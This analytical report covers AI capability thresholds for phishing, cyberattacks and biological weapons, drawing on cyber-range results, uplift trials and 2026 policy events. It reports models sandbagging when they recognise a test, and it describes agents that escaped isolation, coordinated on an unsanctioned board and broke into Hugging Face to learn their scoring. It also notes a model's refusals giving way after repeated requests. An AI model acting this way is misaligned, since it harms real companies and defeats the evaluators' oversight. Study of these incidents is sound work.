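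The following figures are invented. Before testing a model, evaluators think there is a 40 percent chance that it writes phishing emails as well as an expert. A model with this skill passes their writing test 90 percent of the time, and one without it passes 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the skill is

(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75 percent.

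The filter lets through half of expert-level emails, and recipients open 30 percent of those, or 15 percent of all expert-level emails sent. It lets through 20 percent of weaker emails, and recipients open 15 percent of those, or 3 percent of all weaker emails sent. After a pass, the chance that a recipient opens an email is therefore 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.03, or 12 percent. If one opened email in 100 leads to a theft of $1,000, each million emails sent costs victims $1.2 million.

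| | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model writes like an expert | 40% | 75% | 8% |
| Chance that a recipient opens an email | 7.8% | 12% | 3.9% |
| Expected loss per million emails | $780,000 | $1,200,000 | $390,000 |

A developer could set the threshold at an expected loss of $1 million, which this model reaches only if it passes the evaluation. In the network, the loss after a pass would fall to $525,000 if the filter let through only 20 percent of expert-level emails. But the developer doesn't control potential victims' filters, so it would need evidence that most of them have the better filter.

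The method is only as reliable as its sources. Jackson and colleagues report that phishing attacks rose by 311 percent between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but the same industry count has fallen since ChatGPT appeared. The network would therefore give opposite results depending on which comparison it used as evidence of AI's effect. Jackson and colleagues stress that the data are sparse, that industry reports may exaggerate threats and that someone has to keep revising the network.

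Anterola and colleagues' method is better for a rule that several companies must follow, because an auditor can repeat a fixed test. A network is more useful for deciding where the threshold should be and which missing measurement would change the answer most.

### How early the alarm has to come

A threshold set at the danger level comes too late, because safeguards take time to build. The alarm should be at

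danger level − yearly rise × (years to build safeguards + years between tests).

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If safeguards take six months to put in place, the alarm threshold needs to be at least 7 points (14 × 0.5) below the danger level. If evaluators test only every three months, a model could pass the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so the threshold needs to be another 3.5 points lower.

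The estimate of the danger level is also uncertain. If its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer wants a 90 percent chance of having enough time, the developer has to lower the threshold by another 6.4 points (1.28 × 5).

| Reason for the margin | Points |
|---|---|
| Six months to build safeguards | 7.0 |
| Three months between tests | 3.5 |
| Uncertainty about the danger level | 6.4 |
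| Total | 16.9 |

If the estimated danger level is 200, the alarm should be set at about 183. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would have to start 28 points below the danger level, not counting any margin for error.

Progress also comes in jumps. Anterola and colleagues cite scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, which rose from 152 to 161 between two models released 61 days apart in 2026. With a margin of only 7 points, a jump of that size could take a developer's scores from one point below the alarm to one point above the danger level in a single release. Developers should therefore test models during training as well as before release.

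The rate may change. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a separate threshold that a model would reach if it made progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. If a rate of 14 points a year rose fivefold, a 7-point margin would last about five weeks. Evaluators should recalculate the margin whenever the trend changes.

A developer can gain time by delaying its own model, as Anthropic did in November. At the average rate, six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 points of progress, but competitors' models keep improving during the delay. A general index is also a poor measure of any particular misuse. A better indicator would be a repeated test of the misuse itself, with its own rate of progress and danger level.

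### False alarms and misses

An earlier alarm causes fewer misses but more false alarms. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of acting when it isn't and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If an unnecessary delay costs $10 million, missing a real danger costs $190 million, and acting would prevent all the harm, the developer should act once the chance of danger exceeds 5 percent. OpenAI's decision to act when it could not rule out Critical ability follows this logic, since waiting for proof makes sense only if missing a danger costs little.

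The right threshold depends on how the developer releases the model. Nobody can recall open weights, so failing to anticipate misuse is worse than it would be with a hosted service, and the threshold should be lower.

False alarms also cause harm beyond the developer's lost sales. Filters that block most cybersecurity work stop people repairing software as well as people attacking it. Staff and officials may also start to ignore alarms if false ones are frequent. A framework can reduce this harm by using two levels. The first would require only more frequent testing and preparing safeguards, and the second would restrict access. Vetting legitimate users, as Anthropic does, makes the second level less disruptive for defenders.

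### Does publishing a threshold invite gaming?

A company that knows the threshold can try to stay just below it. It could give the model too small a computing budget, stop the test at the first refusal or choose the more favourable of two tests. Anterola and colleagues note that success on the simulated network attack rises with the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off, so a threshold that doesn't fix the budget is easy to avoid. They also suggest that a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. Even if the company doesn't intend to cheat, a model that recognizes a test may perform below its real ability.

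Companies can also change the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its wording on novel chemical and biological weapons, read literally, already applied to many models. It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. The current version applies only to models that can replace scarce world-class specialists, a harder standard to meet. The change may well be a correction, but outsiders cannot tell it apart from raising a limit that models had reached.

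Secrecy would make both problems worse, because outsiders could not tell whether a company had moved its threshold or ignored it. A better approach is to publish the rule, the computing budget and the consequence, but keep the test questions private and have an independent evaluator run them. Anthropic publishes each change to its policy, which lets critics compare versions. But it guarantees a full outside review of its risk reports only when a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information.

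The law can give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. According to Anterola and colleagues, California penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared by the industry. A company that promises a specific response to a specific score therefore takes a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. A common minimum standard would remove the advantage of being vague, but only if a regulator could demand the test results and penalize companies that failed to act on them.

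## Applying the method to cyberattacks and biological weapons

Concern about AI hacking rose sharply in 2026, before anyone had recorded mass harm. Officials were reacting largely to tests and developers' announcements. The method is easiest to apply to cyberattacks, since the tests continued all year. Biological weapons are the hardest case because no AI system is publicly known to have enabled a beginner to make one, and there are no regular incidents to count.

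### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to take over without human help. The first range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

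By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

| Model | Network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
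| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, a second early range | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run.

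The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI compared them to an attacker who already had a foothold. But the models also had no internet access, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than this test could show.

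Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent on this network. That rate may not hold on other networks, since Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The result is strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network that nobody is defending, once they have some access to it. It is weaker evidence that they can break in from outside, and almost no evidence that they can avoid an alert security team.

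The April and December results also don't form a single trend, because the network changed and AISI can't say how much harder Zero Energy is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides a cleaner comparison because it reports both models' results on the same set of challenges. Success rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, from 15 to 30 percent at medium and from 17 to 39 percent at hard. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level. The older model did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for AI models.

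### Forecasts that were too slow

AISI's forecasts repeatedly underestimated progress. AISI measures a *time horizon*, the length of cybersecurity task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate for 80 percent reliability was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new projection too. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

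All-or-nothing scoring helps explain why success on whole networks rose so quickly. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3 percent of the time would complete the attack 3 times in 10, and one that succeeded 98.4 percent of the time would complete it 6 times in 10. The steps are not equally hard or independent, but under these assumptions a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of successful attacks.

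AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and expected it to last. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests the first time. The safety margin in an evaluation threshold therefore has to allow enough time to build the next test as well as safeguards.

### Access: Kimi K3.1 Pro

For most criminals, access to the model matters more than its running cost, which is hardly an obstacle at $168 per attack. A criminal who could extract $10,000 from a victim would cover that cost if about one attack in 60 led to payment. Access is harder because customers of a hosted service don't get the model that AISI tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and limits a more permissive version to approved security professionals.

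Open-weight models remove that obstacle, and the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit the danger before it released one. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise during training, although nobody was deliberately training it to hack. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its practice exercises. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

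Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test. For each task, the model received the code of a real program, a hint about a recently disclosed flaw and three attempts to exploit it. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 percent of tasks, the released version on 81 percent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In log-odds, the removal took away only about a quarter of the gain that the version trained without it had made over Kimi K3.

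This result suggests that developers can't easily separate hacking from programming. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI similarly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

Moonshot justified the release with another moving-baseline argument, which has the same weakness as before. It said Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and it reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

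Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in a joint British and American assessment in July, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In December, an independent test by AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released on 4 November, just under five months after Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June.

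The price of attempting a cyberattack falls along with the barriers to it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a long attempt at a cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, not per success, and the open models got less far. The open models' safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but it complied after a few repeated requests.

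Packaging, the next step in the forecast, seems to need little extra time. Attackers already use software frameworks that let a model plan and run an attack, and a new open-weight model can replace the old one in such a framework. Many of these frameworks were originally written for testing a company's own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones, for making attacks cheaper.

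These steps lead to a forecast that someone can score. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight model should be able to complete Zero Energy between about January and April 2027. If the delay averages 5.5 months with a standard deviation of two months, the chance that one does so by the end of June would be above 95 percent. About 75 percent seems more reasonable, because the latest jump may be harder to match, developers may remove more training data, and perhaps nobody will publish the test. A scorer should count only attempts that begin with the starting conditions AISI intended, without the accidental extra access.

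### The policy response came first

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public because of its hacking ability |
| June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months; a US executive order calls for early government access to leading models |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models |
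| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce weaknesses in widely used cryptography |

Under the executive order, developers would voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two models, which came back on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The withdrawal came three days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which suggests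 hacking ability was a reason, though the timing alone can't prove it.

The cryptography announcement is the clearest case of officials and companies changing their plans because of a laboratory result, without any known misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Joint statement* (2026) said that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer standards.

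These events show that policy salience jumped sometime between April and June. Dating a jump in public concern requires a separate data series.

### Did attacks increase too?

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 software flaws recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

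A steady share means that the number of exploited flaws grew as fast as the total. At 1.4 percent, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers used, compared with fewer than 700 for the whole of 2025. This is not a count of attacks or victims, because criminals can use a single flaw against one company or thousands.

Many of the newly recorded flaws are also good news, because defenders found them first. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The danger comes from flaws that have been found but not yet fixed. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws found with Anthropic's models. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another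 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software, so only about 4 percent were marked as fixed.

On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks had not risen in line with the record number of fixes. Officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation on 3 November, but three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September.

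The statements are compatible if attackers were using AI to exploit old weaknesses rather than newly found ones. The NCSC said the attacks it saw did exploit old weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. But part of the rise may come from relabelling ordinary attacks as AI-assisted, as with AI scams. The NCSC could check this by publishing counts of all comparable intrusions alongside the AI-assisted ones.

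Some misuse came before the jump in concern. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that criminals and groups linked to governments were already using AI tools in cyber operations. The evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that tests and demonstrations produced the policy response before *mass* harm did. Attackers' goals seem to have changed little. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change those goals much but highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency.

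### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

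The break-in came after Anthropic's announcement, the Five Eyes warning, the executive order and the forced withdrawal, so it can't have triggered the first policy response. It probably prolonged and widened the concern. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Hugging Face was a real business that could sue, unlike the invented company in a simulated attack.

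The incident also belongs with accidents and loss of control rather than misuse, since no person wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. But someone who hears about it will reasonably conclude that AI can break into real companies, which makes deliberate hacking more worrying too. As the theory of social amplification describes, alarm about one danger can spread to another.

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. An evaluation of a dangerous ability can therefore cause the kind of incident it is meant to warn about. OpenAI said in August that Astra, then unreleased, had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

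### How hacking differs from voices and images

People could hear cloned voices and see forged images for themselves, but most cannot judge a simulated attack on a company network. They depend on the developer, a government institute or a journalist to explain what it means. This gives whoever announces the result a great deal of influence over the response.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are a rough test of that influence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 matched its model on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anthropic had withheld its model and launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. If capability alone determined attention, the two models would have attracted about the same amount. GPT-5.5 seems to have caused less alarm, either because it came second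 or because its developer presented it differently. Counting news stories in the four weeks after each release would help measure the difference, but it couldn't show which explanation was right.

Anthropic's decision resembles OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the larger versions of GPT-2. Little visible misuse of GPT-2 followed, but within eight months of the Mythos announcement, other developers' models had passed a harder test and an open-weight model had matched Anthropic's June release. The Mythos warning was well founded, even if publicity increased its effect.

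Concern also came at an earlier stage than it had for images. The public reacted to Grok years after beginners could make forged nudes, but officials reacted to Mythos Preview while hardly anyone could use it. According to Axios, the White House was still negotiating for access, although the National Security Agency already had it. Officials were responding to a forecast that criminals would soon have the same ability. The claim that concern follows a crossing therefore holds for cyberattacks only if the crossing is defined by capability rather than access.

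### Trials with beginners in biology

There is no public equivalent of Zero Energy for biological weapons, and building a realistic one would be dangerous. The best available evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have access to AI with people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 beginners into two groups, one that could use language models and one that could use only the internet. From June to August 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of the work of producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

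Too few people finished for the main result to show much about AI's effect. Reliably detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 percent would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had. The separate tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI slightly lowering the chance of success, having no effect or helping a great deal.

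Their analysis also suggests that people with AI got further through the intermediate steps. Similarly, in the early results on AISI's first network, models completed more and more steps before any finished them all, so partial progress may be the early warning here too.

Tests on a computer show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than beginners using them.

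| Trial | Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) | Written answers, scored for accuracy out of 10 | Students 0.25 points higher, experts 0.88 points higher; neither significant | Baseline |
| Anthropic, *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) | Written plan, scored by specialists | 63% with Claude Opus 4 | 25% |
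| Zhang and colleagues | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | Baseline |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 6.6% |

The contrast between the last two trials suggests that AI removes the need for knowledge faster than it removes the need for practical skill. Someone can read a perfect explanation of a technique and still spoil the experiment. This reading is tentative because the trials used different people, models and measures. The laboratory trial also tested models from mid-2025, so its results don't show how much the models of late 2026 would help.

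### Safeguards without proof of danger

Companies acted before a trial had settled the question. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, although it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold that required them. Separate AI systems screened requests and answers for help with the most dangerous weapons, and security measures made the model's weights harder to steal. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level for biology, though it acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

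The protections have limits. Almost 90 percent of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting relevant information from the models despite safeguards. This shows that a developer has to test its safeguards separately from its model. The tasks were not attempts to build a weapon, so the study doesn't show that the safeguards would have failed against one.

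Filtering the training data may work better in biology than it did for hacking. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed material related to biological threats before training small open-weight models. The models stayed ignorant even after further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of such material, and their other abilities did not suffer. Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to separate from general knowledge than hacking is from programming. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and filtering may not work on the largest models.

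### Which measurements carry over

The measure of how much a tool helps novices carries over best to cyberattacks and biological weapons, because it compares people with and without the tool and so captures what the tool adds. The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for fraud.

Measures of access also apply here. As with forged images, a tool's effect depends on which step stops most people. AI that supplies expert knowledge may make little difference while practical skill is the main barrier, but a large difference once something else has lowered that barrier. A trial should include both the best open-weight model and the best hosted one.

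Public realism has no counterpart for biological weapons, because the harm a pathogen does doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. The break-even threshold doesn't help much either. A fraudster stops when fraud is no longer profitable, but someone who wants to kill many people may not expect to earn anything, so a high price gives less protection. Forecasters also can't estimate how many such people there are from forum requests or criminal revenue, which they can use for forged images and phishing.

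The most serious loss in applying the method to biological weapons is data on incidence. About a million phishing attacks occur each quarter, so a change in attackers' methods can show up in the data within months. Biological attacks are so rare that a long period without one is consistent with either a negligible danger or a growing one.

### Waiting for an incident

Companies and legislators had many small cases of fraud and forged images to learn from, but the first successful AI-assisted biological attack might kill thousands of people. That would be far above the threshold for a catastrophe in the AI safety laws of California and New York, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

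Under the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, a large enough loss justifies acting on evidence that would be much too weak for an ordinary fraud. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost $10 million, a missed danger costs $10 billion, and the safeguards would prevent all the harm. They are then worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent in the earlier example, where a miss cost $190 million. These costs are invented.

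The opposing risk, which Bengio and colleagues describe as part of an "evidence dilemma," is that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. Precaution in biology also has drawbacks, since the same models help people develop vaccines and medicines, and a filter can't always distinguish a student from an attacker. That is a reason to prefer measures that a company can reverse, such as screening answers or vetting users, until there is better evidence.

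Evaluators can use an equivalence test to decide when the evidence is good enough. Suppose a developer commits to keeping its safeguards unless a laboratory trial rules out that AI doubles a beginner's chance of success. The trial by Hong and colleagues would not meet that standard, because its plausible range extends to a factor of 2.62. A larger trial might, but only for the models it tested. As new models appear, evaluators would have to repeat the trial with the same tasks, starting early enough to have the results before anyone publishes the weights.
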